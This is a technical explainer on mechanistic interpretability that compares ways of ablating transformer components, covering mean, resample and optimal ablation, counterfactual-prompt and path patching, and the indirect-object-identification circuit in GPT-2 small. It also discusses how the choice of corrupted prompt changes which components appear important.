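# Optimal ablation and counterfactual-prompt patching: two ways to define the removal of a transformer component

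## Removing a component from a transformer: what is replaced and what is measured

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a probability for every token that could come next. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which internal parts carry out which steps of this computation, and how results pass between them. Their standard experiment is ablation, in which they disable one part, run the model again and check how much its predictions change. If the predictions hardly change, the part probably contributes little to the task.

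Later components of a transformer always take in the outputs of earlier ones, so removing a component means replacing its output with another value. The measured drop in performance depends on which value is used. Two methods are meant to make this choice less arbitrary. Counterfactual-prompt patching takes the value from running the model on a nearly identical prompt, and optimal ablation uses the constant that reduces performance the least.

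### The transformer as a graph

For each token of the input, a transformer maintains a vector called the residual stream. The vector starts as an embedding, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, and at any depth it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

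Attention heads and multi-layer perceptrons (MLP layers) do the writing. A head moves information from one token's position to another's, while an MLP layer works on each position separately. The heads of one layer run side by side, and their outputs add up. If $r_i$ is the stream after layer $i$, then

$$r_i = r_{i-1} + \sum_k \mathrm{Attn}_{i,k} + \mathrm{MLP}_i ,$$

where $\mathrm{Attn}_{i,k}$ is the output of the layer's $k$-th head. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into one score per vocabulary token, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

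Because everything passes through a running sum, a head in layer 2 feeds every later layer and the final output. This makes it natural to draw the model as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLP layers, with an edge from each node to every later one. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model that most of the relevant studies use, has 12 layers with 12 heads and one MLP layer each, or 156 nodes. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) puts the number of edges at about 32,000. The count is high because every head has three separate inputs (query, key and value), and each receives an edge from every node in the layers below.

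Researchers can also divide the model more finely, into single neurons or directions in the residual stream. Here, "component" means any part whose output they can replace during a run: a head, an MLP layer, a direction, a token's embedding, or one edge between two parts.

Leaving a node out of a sum is the same as setting its output to zero, so even this simple form of removal assigns the node a value. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about its own first attempt at removing nodes. Zero can also be a drastic choice. Suppose that a head's output along some direction averages 5 and varies between 4 and 6 depending on the prompt. The later layers were trained with roughly 5 always present. Removing the head changes this input to 0, a shift five times as large as the head's largest deviation from its average.

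### Setting a component to a chosen value

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) uses a notation that makes the replacement value explicit. Let $M(x)$ be the model's prediction on prompt $x$, and let $A(x)$ be the value of component $A$ on that prompt. Then $M_A(x, a)$ is the prediction on $x$ with $A$ set to $a$. To compute it, a researcher runs the model as usual up to $A$, replaces $A(x)$ with $a$, and runs the rest of the model from there with the weights unchanged. Setting $A$ to its own value changes nothing, so $M_A(x, A(x)) = M(x)$. This procedure is generally called activation patching, and $a$ often comes from a run on another prompt.

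The result depends on whether $A$ is a node or an edge. In GPT-2 small, whose layers are numbered 0 to 11, the output of MLP 10 goes to the heads and the MLP of layer 11, and also directly to the logits. Replacing the node changes all of these inputs, so the logits shift both directly and through layer 11. Replacing only the edge from MLP 10 to the logits changes the direct contribution, while layer 11 still receives the original value. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, used this edge to explain why they preferred the narrower intervention. Replacing the node would not have let them separate the layer's own effect from that of the components downstream.

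Replacing individual edges can distinguish circuits that look the same when whole nodes are replaced. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) compares a circuit where component A affects the output C only through B with one where A affects C directly and B reads A and amplifies the signal. Testing the direct connection from A to C tells them apart, because only the second circuit has one. Edge replacement requires more computation and more complicated code than node replacement.

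### Two running examples

Most of the evidence on ablation methods comes from a handful of small tasks, and two of them recur constantly.

Indirect object identification (IOI) is the task of completing a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the correct name, here "Mary". A simple procedure solves it by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. On 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one 99.3% of the time.

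In the Greater-Than task, the model completes a prompt such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18__", where any two-digit number above 12 is correct. Hanna and colleagues introduced the task with slightly different wording. They scored the model by subtracting the total probability of the invalid end years from that of the valid ones. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 small reached about 0.82.

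Both tasks depend on a few tokens of the prompt, and for both, researchers have worked out by hand which heads and MLP layers matter. The results of a new ablation method can therefore be compared with these manual findings.

### Measuring the damage

For IOI, the usual measure is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". GPT-2 small averages 3.56. Logits are on a logarithmic scale, so a difference of 3.5 means odds of about 33 to 1 for the correct name (*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, 2023). The measure ignores any component that raises both logits equally, which makes it useful for studying how the model chooses between the names rather than how it knows that a name comes next. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommends it over probability, partly because probability can fail to reveal components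 that work against the right answer. However, a drop in the logit difference can come from a lower logit for "Mary" or a higher one for "John", and the measure doesn't distinguish between them.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares whole predictions. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the next token,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)} .$$

The divergence is zero when $P$ and $Q$ match, and grows as $Q$ gives lower probability to tokens that are likely under $P$. If the full model puts 90% on Mary and 10% on John, and the ablated model puts 50% on each, the divergence is about 0.37. If $Q$ gives zero probability to a token that has nonzero probability under $P$, the divergence is infinite.

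Li and Janson build their measure of importance on it. They define the ablation loss gap, written $\Delta$, as the rise in loss when a component is ablated, with the full model's own predictions as the target. The full model has zero divergence from itself, so the rise is simply

$$\Delta(M, A) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(X) \,\|\, M_{\setminus A}(X)\big) ,$$

where $D$ is the set of task prompts and $M_{\setminus A}$ is the model with $A$ ablated.

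A researcher could instead score the ablated model against the correct answers, which can give different results. Wang and colleagues found attention heads in GPT-2 small that lower the correct name's logit. They guessed that these heads hedge the model's predictions to limit the loss when the model is wrong. Replacing such a head's contribution to the output raises the logit difference, so the ablation looks like an improvement when scored against the correct answers. A researcher who kept only the helpful parts could end up with a fragment that outperforms the model it is meant to explain. If the target is the model's own predictions, any departure from them counts as damage and $\Delta$ can never fall below zero. Scoring against the correct answers is therefore suited to studying how well the model does the task, and scoring against its own predictions to studying why it predicts what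 it does.

Comparing against the model's own prediction also gives a much more precise estimate from each prompt, because the prediction is a full distribution while the correct answer is a single token. But as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, KL divergence also picks up variation irrelevant to the behavior being studied. In IOI sentences, the correct name gets only 49% of the probability on average. A component that moves the remaining probability among other words raises $\Delta$ even if it doesn't affect the choice between Mary and John.

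### Circuits and faithfulness

Ablation can also test a proposed circuit, a subset of components or edges claimed to carry out some behaviour. Researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains, which is called the circuit's faithfulness. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for IOI. When they held the other heads at average values, the logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance.

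Recent work often measures faithfulness with KL divergence. *MechRL* (2026) uses $1 - \mathrm{KL}/\mathrm{KL}_{\text{cut}}$, where $\mathrm{KL}$ is the circuit's divergence from the full model and $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{cut}}$ is the divergence with every edge ablated. A circuit that matches the full model perfectly scores 1, and an empty circuit scores 0.

Testing a circuit by ablating everything outside it replaces far more of the model than ablating a single component does, so the replacement values can affect the result more. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two ablated in the same way. The studies differed in whether they ablated nodes or edges, which token positions they ablated, and what replacement values they used. Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness scores were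 highly sensitive to such choices, and concluded that the ablation partly determines what task the circuit has to perform. A percentage like Wang and colleagues' 87% therefore depends on both the circuit and how the rest of the model was ablated.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

The definition of faithfulness in *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, lists three replacement values: zero, a mean, or a resampled value. All three work on any task without special preparation, but each introduces something arbitrary.

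Zero ablation computes $M_A(x, 0)$. As in the example of the head that averages 5, later layers may rely on a component's average output as a constant offset, or bias term. Wang and colleagues suspected this was why zero ablation gave them noisy results. Zero would fairly represent a component's absence in a model trained with components randomly set to zero, since later layers would have learned to treat it that way. But Li and Janson note that such training changes the model and encourages it to spread the same work over many components, which makes it harder to analyse. Li and Subramani (2026) still used zero ablation in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* to test whether circuits are specific to their tasks, then repeated the experiments with means instead of zeros and reached the same conclusions. So the choice doesn't always matter, at least for coarse questions that a drop in accuracy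 can settle.

Mean ablation sets the component to its average over a set of prompts, $M_A(x, \mathbb{E}_{X' \sim D}[A(X')])$. This keeps the offset and anything else the prompts share, and removes only what varies between them, so the outcome depends on which prompts are averaged. For instance, a mean over IOI sentences retains the information that some name occurs twice, which is half of what is needed to solve the task.

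The average may also be a value that the component never takes. Suppose that a component outputs −1 and +1 equally often, and that the rest of the network uses only the absolute value of this output. The component makes no difference to the prediction, because the absolute value is always 1. But its mean is 0, so mean ablation gives the rest of the network an input that never occurs in normal operation. The experiment can then measure damage from removing a component that conveyed nothing useful. Li and Janson show that no constant does better than the mean if the rest of the model responds linearly to the component and the loss is squared error. Transformers are mostly far from linear, so the mean can be an arbitrarily bad choice for them.

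Resample ablation draws a random prompt $X'$ from the task and computes $M_A(x, A(X'))$. The component really produces the inserted value, but on a different prompt, so the value carries that prompt's content. If a head carries the name "Mary" and the random prompt is about Alice and Bob, the head now carries "Alice" or "Bob". The measured damage therefore combines the effect of losing the correct information with the effect of inserting false information.

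Li and Janson use a toy classifier to show how large the second effect can be. The classifier has two possible inputs, $x$ and $x'$, and relies entirely on component $A$ to tell them apart. The intact model assigns probability 1 to the correct label for each input. Without the information in $A$, a sensible model would give each label a probability of 0.5, at a KL divergence of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Inserting $A(x')$ into a run on $x$ instead makes the model assign probability 1 to the wrong label, so the divergence is infinite. If the inserted value is drawn at random, it sometimes matches the input and the divergence is zero, but the average is still infinite.

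In the toy case it is obvious what an uninformed model should output, but in a real transformer nobody knows this in advance, and no predefined value represents "no information" from a component. Counterfactual patching and optimal ablation are two ways of looking for a value that can replace $A(x)$ and leave the rest of the model as if the component had supplied nothing about the prompt.

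## Patching activations from a minimally different prompt

Resample ablation takes its replacement value from a run on any prompt in the task, so the value can reflect a different sentence structure, place and object as well as different names. In counterfactual patching, the researcher writes a second prompt that differs from the first only in the few tokens under study, and takes the replacement value from a run on that prompt.

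### The procedure on one sentence

For example, we might test attention head 9.9 (head 9 of layer 9, counting both from 0) on the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

1. Write the matched prompt, also called the counterfactual or corrupted prompt. With three unrelated names in place of the originals, it could read "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". The grammar, place and object stay the same, but no name repeats, so the sentence no longer has a single correct completion. Each new name must take up as many tokens as the old one, because the model computes a separate activation at every position and the two prompts have to line up.
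2. Run the model on the matched prompt and store the output of head 9.9 at each position.
3. Run the model on the original sentence. When the computation reaches head 9.9, overwrite its output with the stored one, and let the later layers continue from there.
4. Compare the logit difference, "Mary" minus "John", with its value in an untouched run.

If $\pi(x)$ is the matched prompt for $x$, the patched prediction is $M_A(x, A(\pi(x)))$. This differs from resample ablation only in using $\pi(x)$ instead of an independently drawn prompt.

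Suppose the untouched run gives a logit difference of 3.5 and the patched run gives 2.1. To make such numbers comparable between tasks, Zhang and Nanda rescale them with a third run, on the matched prompt alone:

$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}} .$$

All three terms compare the same two names, Mary and John. If the matched prompt scores 0, favouring neither name, the patched run keeps 60% of the original preference. A researcher then averages the result over many sentence pairs and repeats the experiment for each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads.

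### Where the idea came from

Overwriting one internal value with its value under an edited input comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the routes by which a treatment affects an outcome. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied this analysis to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. In their example, a drug causes headaches, and some patients treat these with aspirin, which also affects their illness. The drug therefore affects the illness both directly and through the aspirin, the mediator. In a language model, the treatment is an edit to the prompt, and the mediator is a neuron or an attention head.

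Their subject was gender bias. After "The nurse said that", the model in their worked example gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to about 13. To find out how much of this change passes through a given mediator, let $u$ be the original prompt, $u'$ the edited one, and $y(u; z)$ the ratio when the model runs on $u$ with the mediator set to $z$. The natural indirect and direct effects are

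$$\mathrm{NIE} = \mathbb{E}_u\!\left[\frac{y(u;\, z(u'))}{y(u)} - 1\right], \qquad \mathrm{NDE} = \mathbb{E}_u\!\left[\frac{y(u';\, z(u))}{y(u)} - 1\right].$$

For the indirect effect, the prompt still reads "nurse" and only the mediator is set to its value from the "man" prompt, as in the patching step above. For the direct effect, the prompt reads "man" and the mediator is held at its value from the "nurse" prompt.

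The method works more cleanly on models than in medicine because a researcher can run a model on both prompts, and with any mixture of their activations, whereas nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. On one set of sentences about pronouns, Vig and colleagues found that intervening on 10 heads of GPT-2 small had as large an effect as intervening on all 144.

### Path patching

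If overwriting a head's output lowers the logit difference, the head may have been writing "Mary" into the output directly, or it may have been feeding a later head that does so. Wang and colleagues devised path patching to tell these cases apart. The method uses a sender (the head under test) and a receiver (a later head's query, key or value input, or the final state of the residual stream).

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on the matched one, and store all activations.
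2. Run the original again with the sender's output taken from the matched sentence and every other head frozen at its original output. Let the MLP layers recompute, and record what arrives at the receiver.
3. Run the original a last time, overwriting only the receiver with the recorded value. Let everything after it recompute, and read the logit difference.

Freezing the other heads in step 2 isolates the sender's direct effect on the receiver. Because those heads' outputs can't change, the sender can influence the receiver only straight along the residual stream or through MLP layers. "Direct" therefore means "not through another attention head", a choice that suited a study of attention heads.

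Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. Their example is a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, which each add their output to the stream:

$$G(x) = x + f_0(x) + f_1\big(x + f_0(x)\big).$$

The input appears four times in this formula, once for each path to the output. Giving each appearance its own variable yields

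$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = x_0 + f_0(x_1) + f_1\big(x_2 + f_0(x_3)\big).$$

To test the claim that $f_1$ does not use $f_0$'s output, a researcher sets $x_3$ to the matched prompt and the other three to the original. If the claim is right, the output stays the same.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching to test the standard account of induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding the previous occurrence of the current token and predicting what followed it. They drew the replacement text at random from a web corpus, since path patching doesn't require a matched prompt. In a two-layer model, the paths named in the standard account explained only 28% of these heads' effect on the loss. Adding paths through more of the first-layer heads raised the figure to 49%. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, and Miller and colleagues describe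 full path-by-path tests as often intractable.

### The circuit for indirect object identification

Wang and colleagues used path patching to trace how GPT-2 small solves the IOI task, starting from the logits and working backwards. They first patched the direct path from each head to the logits. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 greatly reduced the logit difference. These heads attend mainly to "Mary" and copy the name they attend to, so the researchers called them Name Movers. Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised the logit difference.

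Next they looked for what directs the Name Movers' attention by patching paths into their query inputs. They found four heads, and patching all four shifted the Name Movers' attention towards the first "John". They applied the same procedure to the inputs of those four heads, and then one step further back, and found the Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token heads. The researchers found the Backup Name Movers separately, when they knocked out the Name Movers and patched the direct paths to the logits again.

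| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next token, "went" |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce the same signal, using the Previous Token heads |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the Name Movers' attention away from "John" |
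| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over when the Name Movers are knocked out |

The circuit includes 26 heads, each only at particular positions in the sentence. These make up 1.1% of all head-position pairs. The researchers left the MLP layers intact throughout.

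Simpler patching would have missed much of this circuit. Zhang and Nanda patched the whole output of one head at a time, using a matched prompt in which "Mary" replaces the second "John", and detected only one of the three Name Movers. They concluded that finding the full circuit had taken both path patching and extensive manual inspection, although they detected more Name Movers when they changed other tokens.

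### Single values for tracing, averages for testing

Wang and colleagues used two replacement values, which are easy to confuse because both come from the same set of sentences. They called the distribution of ordinary IOI sentences $p_{\mathrm{IOI}}$. A second distribution, $p_{\mathrm{ABC}}$, uses the same templates with three unrelated names, as in the Alice, Bob and Carol sentence.

For path patching, they paired each IOI sentence with its own $p_{\mathrm{ABC}}$ counterpart and inserted the value from that one sentence. To test the circuit, they had to knock out everything outside it, and for this they used averages. Each head's output at each position became its mean over $p_{\mathrm{ABC}}$ sentences built from the same template:

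$$\mathbb{E}\big[A(X') \,\big|\, X' \sim p_{\mathrm{ABC}},\ X' \text{ has the template of } x\big].$$

Li and Janson call this kind of replacement counterfactual mean ablation.

They averaged over $p_{\mathrm{ABC}}$, where no name repeats, because a mean over $p_{\mathrm{IOI}}$ would retain the information that a name repeats.

Averaging stays within a template because the same position can have different grammatical roles in different templates. The tenth item, counting the comma, is a name in "After John and Mary went to the store, John gave…" but a place in "Friends John and Mary found a drink at the store…". Averaging across both templates would mix these roles, and the knockout would destroy grammatical information unrelated to choosing between Mary and John.

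The two kinds of value have the same drawbacks as resample and mean ablation, respectively. A single value can carry a specific wrong name, such as "Alice", and an average may not match the head's output on any sentence.

Miller and colleagues found that the circuit reproduced less of the model's logit difference with single $p_{\mathrm{ABC}}$ values than with means. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, repeated the comparison on a scale where 0 is the score with every head ablated and 1 is the full model's score. The 26-head circuit scored 0.96 with means and 0.64 with single values.

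### Faithful on average, but incomplete

The circuit kept 87% of the full model's average logit difference of 3.56 when template means replaced all other heads. Wang and colleagues did not consider this sufficient, because a circuit can be faithful and still leave out half of a mechanism. If a model contains two identical circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and either is enough to produce the answer, a researcher who finds only $C_1$ will measure perfect faithfulness.

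They therefore added a test of completeness. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, then knocking out the same heads in both should affect both equally. Let $F$ be the average logit difference, $M$ the model, $C$ the circuit and $K$ any set of heads from the circuit. The incompleteness score is

$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big| ,$$

and it should be small for every $K$. In the toy case, setting $K = C_1$ reveals the problem. The circuit is then empty, while the model still has $C_2$ and solves the task.

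A circuit of 26 heads has too many subsets to check them all. Random subsets gave small scores, and so did knocking out one class of heads at a time. The researchers then built $K$ greedily, adding one head at a time to make the score as large as possible, and found sets that scored up to 3.09, close to the model's entire preference for the correct name (3.56). One of these sets combined two Name Movers, two Induction heads and a Previous Token head. Because the sets mixed classes, the researchers couldn't say what the circuit was missing.

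A smaller circuit, without the Negative and Backup Name Movers and with fewer Duplicate Token and Induction heads, was even more faithful to the full model. Its logit difference was off by 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. Yet random and class-by-class knockouts were enough to show that it was incomplete, so faithfulness alone would have favored the worse explanation.

The averages also hide large differences between sentences. Miller and colleagues found that the share of the logit difference recovered varied widely from prompt to prompt, with some extreme outliers. The circuit also accounts for the model's correct answers much better than its errors. In Zhang and colleagues' test set of 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name in 884. With means as replacement values, the circuit made the same choice as the model on more than 99% of the sentences the model got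 right, but on only 15% of those it got wrong. With single $p_{\mathrm{ABC}}$ values, it reproduced 41% of the errors but agreed on only 91% of the correct answers. In a separate experiment with means, adding heads at 63 further positions raised agreement on the errors from 14% to 75% and barely changed agreement on the correct answers.

Wang and colleagues' third criterion, minimality, is that every head in the circuit must be needed. For each head, they found a set of other heads whose removal revealed that head's own contribution, which was always at least 1% of the original logit difference. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applies all three criteria with both resampled and mean values. Its final circuit of 189 heads scores higher than the intact model, so a circuit can also fail to match the model's behaviour by performing better than the model does.

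### Noising and denoising

So far, we have run the model on the original prompt and replaced one component's value with its value on the corrupted prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising. In denoising, we run the model on the corrupted prompt and set one component to its value on the original. Noising tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, while denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

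These two tests can give opposite answers. Suppose that components $A$ and $B$ both output 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and that a third component $C$ combines their outputs and determines the answer. The table shows the value of $C$ before and after patching $A$ alone.

| | Noising $A$ | Denoising $A$ |
|---|---|---|
| $C = A \text{ AND } B$ | 1 → 0, behaviour breaks | 0 → 0, no effect |
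| $C = A \text{ OR } B$ | 1 → 1, no effect | 0 → 1, behaviour returns |

If the behaviour needs both $A$ and $B$ (AND), noising either one breaks it, so noising identifies both. Denoising only $A$ doesn't restore the behaviour, because $B$ still has its corrupted value. If either component is enough (OR), noising only $A$ has no effect, because $B$ still supplies the answer. A researcher who relied on noising components one at a time would conclude that neither matters, whereas denoising either one restores the behaviour and so identifies both.

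*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this example to explain why circuits come out incomplete. It adds a third kind of combination, ADDER, in which each input contributes its own share and patching in either direction finds every input. Most automated methods for finding circuits rely on noising, so they recover AND and ADDER combinations in full but can miss inputs to an OR. Favoring small circuits makes this worse, because one input to an OR is enough for faithfulness and the search will drop the others.

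Chen and colleagues propose running both the noising and denoising searches and comparing the results. Edges found only by noising belong to ANDs, edges found only by denoising belong to ORs, and edges found by both belong to ADDERs. If one search is stricter than the other, some ADDER edges end up in the wrong group. In the language models they studied, ORs typically joined backup routes for the same function, and ANDs often joined different functions that were all needed.

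A component that passes a denoising test may depend on a long chain of earlier components that the test doesn't reveal. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Noising shows that the head and the neuron are both necessary, but denoising the neuron alone restores "Prize", because the neuron's stored value already includes the effect of the head.

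The direction of patching also matters when testing whole circuits. If we run the corrupted prompt and restore the circuit's components to their original values, the restored outputs also reach components outside the circuit, which can then help with the task. Miller and colleagues point out that running the original prompt and noising every edge outside the circuit prevents this.

### Why researchers prefer matched prompts

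A value taken from a single matched prompt is always one the model produces, unlike zero or a mean. If the matched prompt is a normal example of the task, the whole corrupted run is also ordinary. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", they got another valid IOI sentence whose answer is "John", and the Name Movers attended to the names as usual, with the names' roles swapped.

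The inserted value is also more consistent with the model's other activations than a value from a random prompt would be. The patched run still combines activations from two sentences, so a head that now encodes "Alice" conflicts with other heads that encode "Mary". But because the sentences share a template, the value doesn't also introduce a name where the original sentence has a place. Li and Janson consider this consistency the main reason for the method's popularity. They accept that, where a good matched prompt exists, patching may be the best earlier method for measuring what a model loses without a component's information.

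They object that the method takes work and judgement, because someone has to design the matched prompts separately for every task. Broad behaviours may have no suitable prompts. The inserted value also still depends on the original prompt, so they count this as only a partial ablation.

Because the two prompts differ so little, patching can find only the components that respond to that difference. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these finds components whose outputs depend on which politician is named. A component that detects that the answer should be a country would have much the same output on both prompts, so patching it would change almost nothing, even if the model couldn't answer without it.

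## How the choice of corrupted prompt decides what is removed

A researcher can corrupt the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" by changing who the people are, whether anyone is named twice, or which of the two is named twice. Each change removes different information, so the same attention head can look essential with one corrupted prompt and irrelevant with another.

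### Four corruptions of one sentence

The table shows what happens to four pieces of information in the original sentence. That sentence repeats the name of the second of the two people, and the answer is "Mary".

| Corrupted prompt | Identity of the names | Fact that a name repeats | Position of the repeated name | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three unrelated names: "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to" | Removed | Removed | Removed | Removed (no single answer) |
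| New names, repetition kept: "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a drink to" | Removed | Kept | Kept | Changed to "Alice" |
| Second "John" becomes "Mary": "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" | Kept | Kept | Reversed | Reversed to "John" |
| Second "John" becomes "Carol": "When Mary and John went to the store, Carol gave a drink to" | Kept for Mary and John | Removed | Removed | Removed ("Mary" and "John" both fit) |

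Suppose that a head at the second "John" signals only that this name has occurred before, and where. If the new prompt uses Alice and Bob but still repeats the second name, the head's output barely changes, so patching it has almost no effect and the head looks unimportant. If the new prompt has three different names instead, the signal disappears, and patching the same head hurts performance. Patching a Name Mover head, which copies a name to the output, has an effect with either prompt, because the head then carries a name from the new prompt, such as "Alice", instead of "Mary".

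Comparing several corruptions can therefore help identify what information a head carries. If patching the head affects the output when the corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Carol", but not when it changes all the names and keeps the repetition pattern, the head probably carries information about the repetition rather than the names.

Some corruptions also prevent patching from detecting whole stages of the computation. GPT-2 passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so if the two prompts are identical up to the second "John", the model's activations before that point are identical too. The Previous Token heads in the IOI circuit act at "went", which comes earlier in the sentence. If a researcher changes only the second "John", patching these heads at "went" has no effect, however important they are.

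The choice of corrupted prompt also affects what a score means. Suppose that patching a head lowers the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" from 3.5 to 0. If the corrupted prompt favours neither name, the rescaled score is 0, meaning that none of the original preference is left. But if the corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary", it favours "John" with a logit difference of around −3.5, and the same result scores about 0.5. In this case, the head's patched value supports the wrong answer as well as removing support for the right one.

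The standard corruption for Greater-Than changes the last two digits of the start year to "01". In an example from Li and Janson, a conflict that began in 1889 now begins in 1801. The century and grammar stay the same, but the end year is almost unrestricted, since 98 two-digit endings are greater than 01 and only 10 are greater than 89. Because 1801 is also a year, a component that carried "89" now carries "01" rather than no information. The corruption is also much stronger for some prompts than for others. It makes 88 more endings valid if the original year is 1889, but only 11 more if it is 1812.

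### An ambiguous description

Li and Janson's account of the IOI corruption leaves it unclear which information they removed. In their main text, they describe Wang and colleagues' prompts as replacing the names with "random distinct names", which most naturally means three different names, as in the Alice, Bob and Carol sentence. But their appendix gives an example where a name still repeats. In the original prompt, Alice and Bob find a bone and Alice gives it away. In the corrupted prompt, Charlie and David find it and Charlie gives it away, so the repeated name is new but appears in the same positions as before.

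The phrase could also mean that each original name gets its own new name, which would fit the printed pair. Only the code that generated the prompts would show which meaning is correct. If the experiments used pairs like the printed one, patching preserved the information that a name repeats and where it repeats. Heads that only detect the repetition would then get low importance scores, although the task depends on them. With three unrelated names, they would score much higher. Li and Janson compare other ablation methods with counterfactual patching, so the choice of names would also affect how well those methods appear to agree with it.

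### Why the prompts must line up token by token

Patching swaps a component's outputs position by position, which makes sense only if each position plays the same role in both prompts. Li and Janson give three examples where this condition fails.

The first is negation. Adding "not" to a sentence about Paris shifts every later word by one position:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
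|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Paris | is | a | city | in | the | country | of | |
| Corrupted | Paris | is | not | a | city | in | the | country | of |

The model predicts the country's name at position 8, which holds "of". In the corrupted prompt, position 8 holds "country", where the model predicts "of" as the next word. Patching a late head there inserts an activation from a different prediction, so the resulting damage is little evidence about negation. A researcher could keep the lengths equal by comparing "not" with "also", but this would measure the difference between two adverbs instead of the effect of adding one.

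Equal length isn't enough either. Li and Janson's second example swaps the order of two directions, so that "make a left turn, then walk forward one block" becomes "walk forward one block, then make a left turn". Both versions have the same number of words, but they take the walker to different places, and only the comma and "then" keep their positions.

Misspellings misalign the prompts because the tokenizer splits unfamiliar strings into more tokens. In the third example, "spelling" becomes three tokens when misspelled and "the" becomes two, so the prompts are already three positions apart at the next word.

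Li and Janson also offer some evidence that alignment affects the measurements. Resample ablation, which uses a random prompt from the task, does relatively little damage on Greater-Than and much more on IOI. Their Greater-Than prompts all share one template, so two random prompts differ only in the noun and the years. Their IOI prompts come from several templates, so two random prompts may differ at nearly every position. This fits their explanation, but the two tasks also differ in other ways. A cleaner test would compare resampling IOI prompts from the same template with resampling them from different templates.

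The need for alignment still limits which behaviours researchers study. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) requires a corrupted prompt to have the same form as the original but a different correct answer, so it covers four tasks where such pairs are easy to make: IOI, subject–verb agreement, continuing a repeated sequence, and completing Python documentation. Even this definition allows two of the IOI corruptions in the table, the one with new names and the one that reverses the answer. It excludes the corruption with three unrelated names that Wang and colleagues used.

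### Does a different contrast give a different circuit?

In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) compared several corruptions on the same task, using ESM-3, a model that fills in missing amino acids in protein sequences. Each sequence contained a segment that occurs twice, exactly or with small differences. They hid one amino acid in one copy, which the model could recover from the other copy. They then corrupted the other copy by replacing its amino acids with the most similar or least similar ones, shuffling their order, or masking them.

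The same corruptions did far less harm when applied, as a control, to a segment outside the repeat, at the same distance from the hidden amino acid's copy but on the other side. The model's errors therefore came from losing the repeat and not simply from having a damaged sequence. Corrupting only 20% of the copy had a weaker effect than corrupting all of it.

For four of the corruptions, Pomerants and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that kept 85% of the model's performance. Using similar amino acids gave the smallest circuits, and the circuits from the other corruptions largely contained them. A circuit found with one corruption was about as faithful when tested with another. Of the individual neurons found with similar amino acids, 83% were also found with shuffling, though the figure was 73.5% for neurons that respond to biological properties such as chemical similarity. The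 researchers concluded that the choice of corruption affects the size of the circuit more than the mechanism it reveals.

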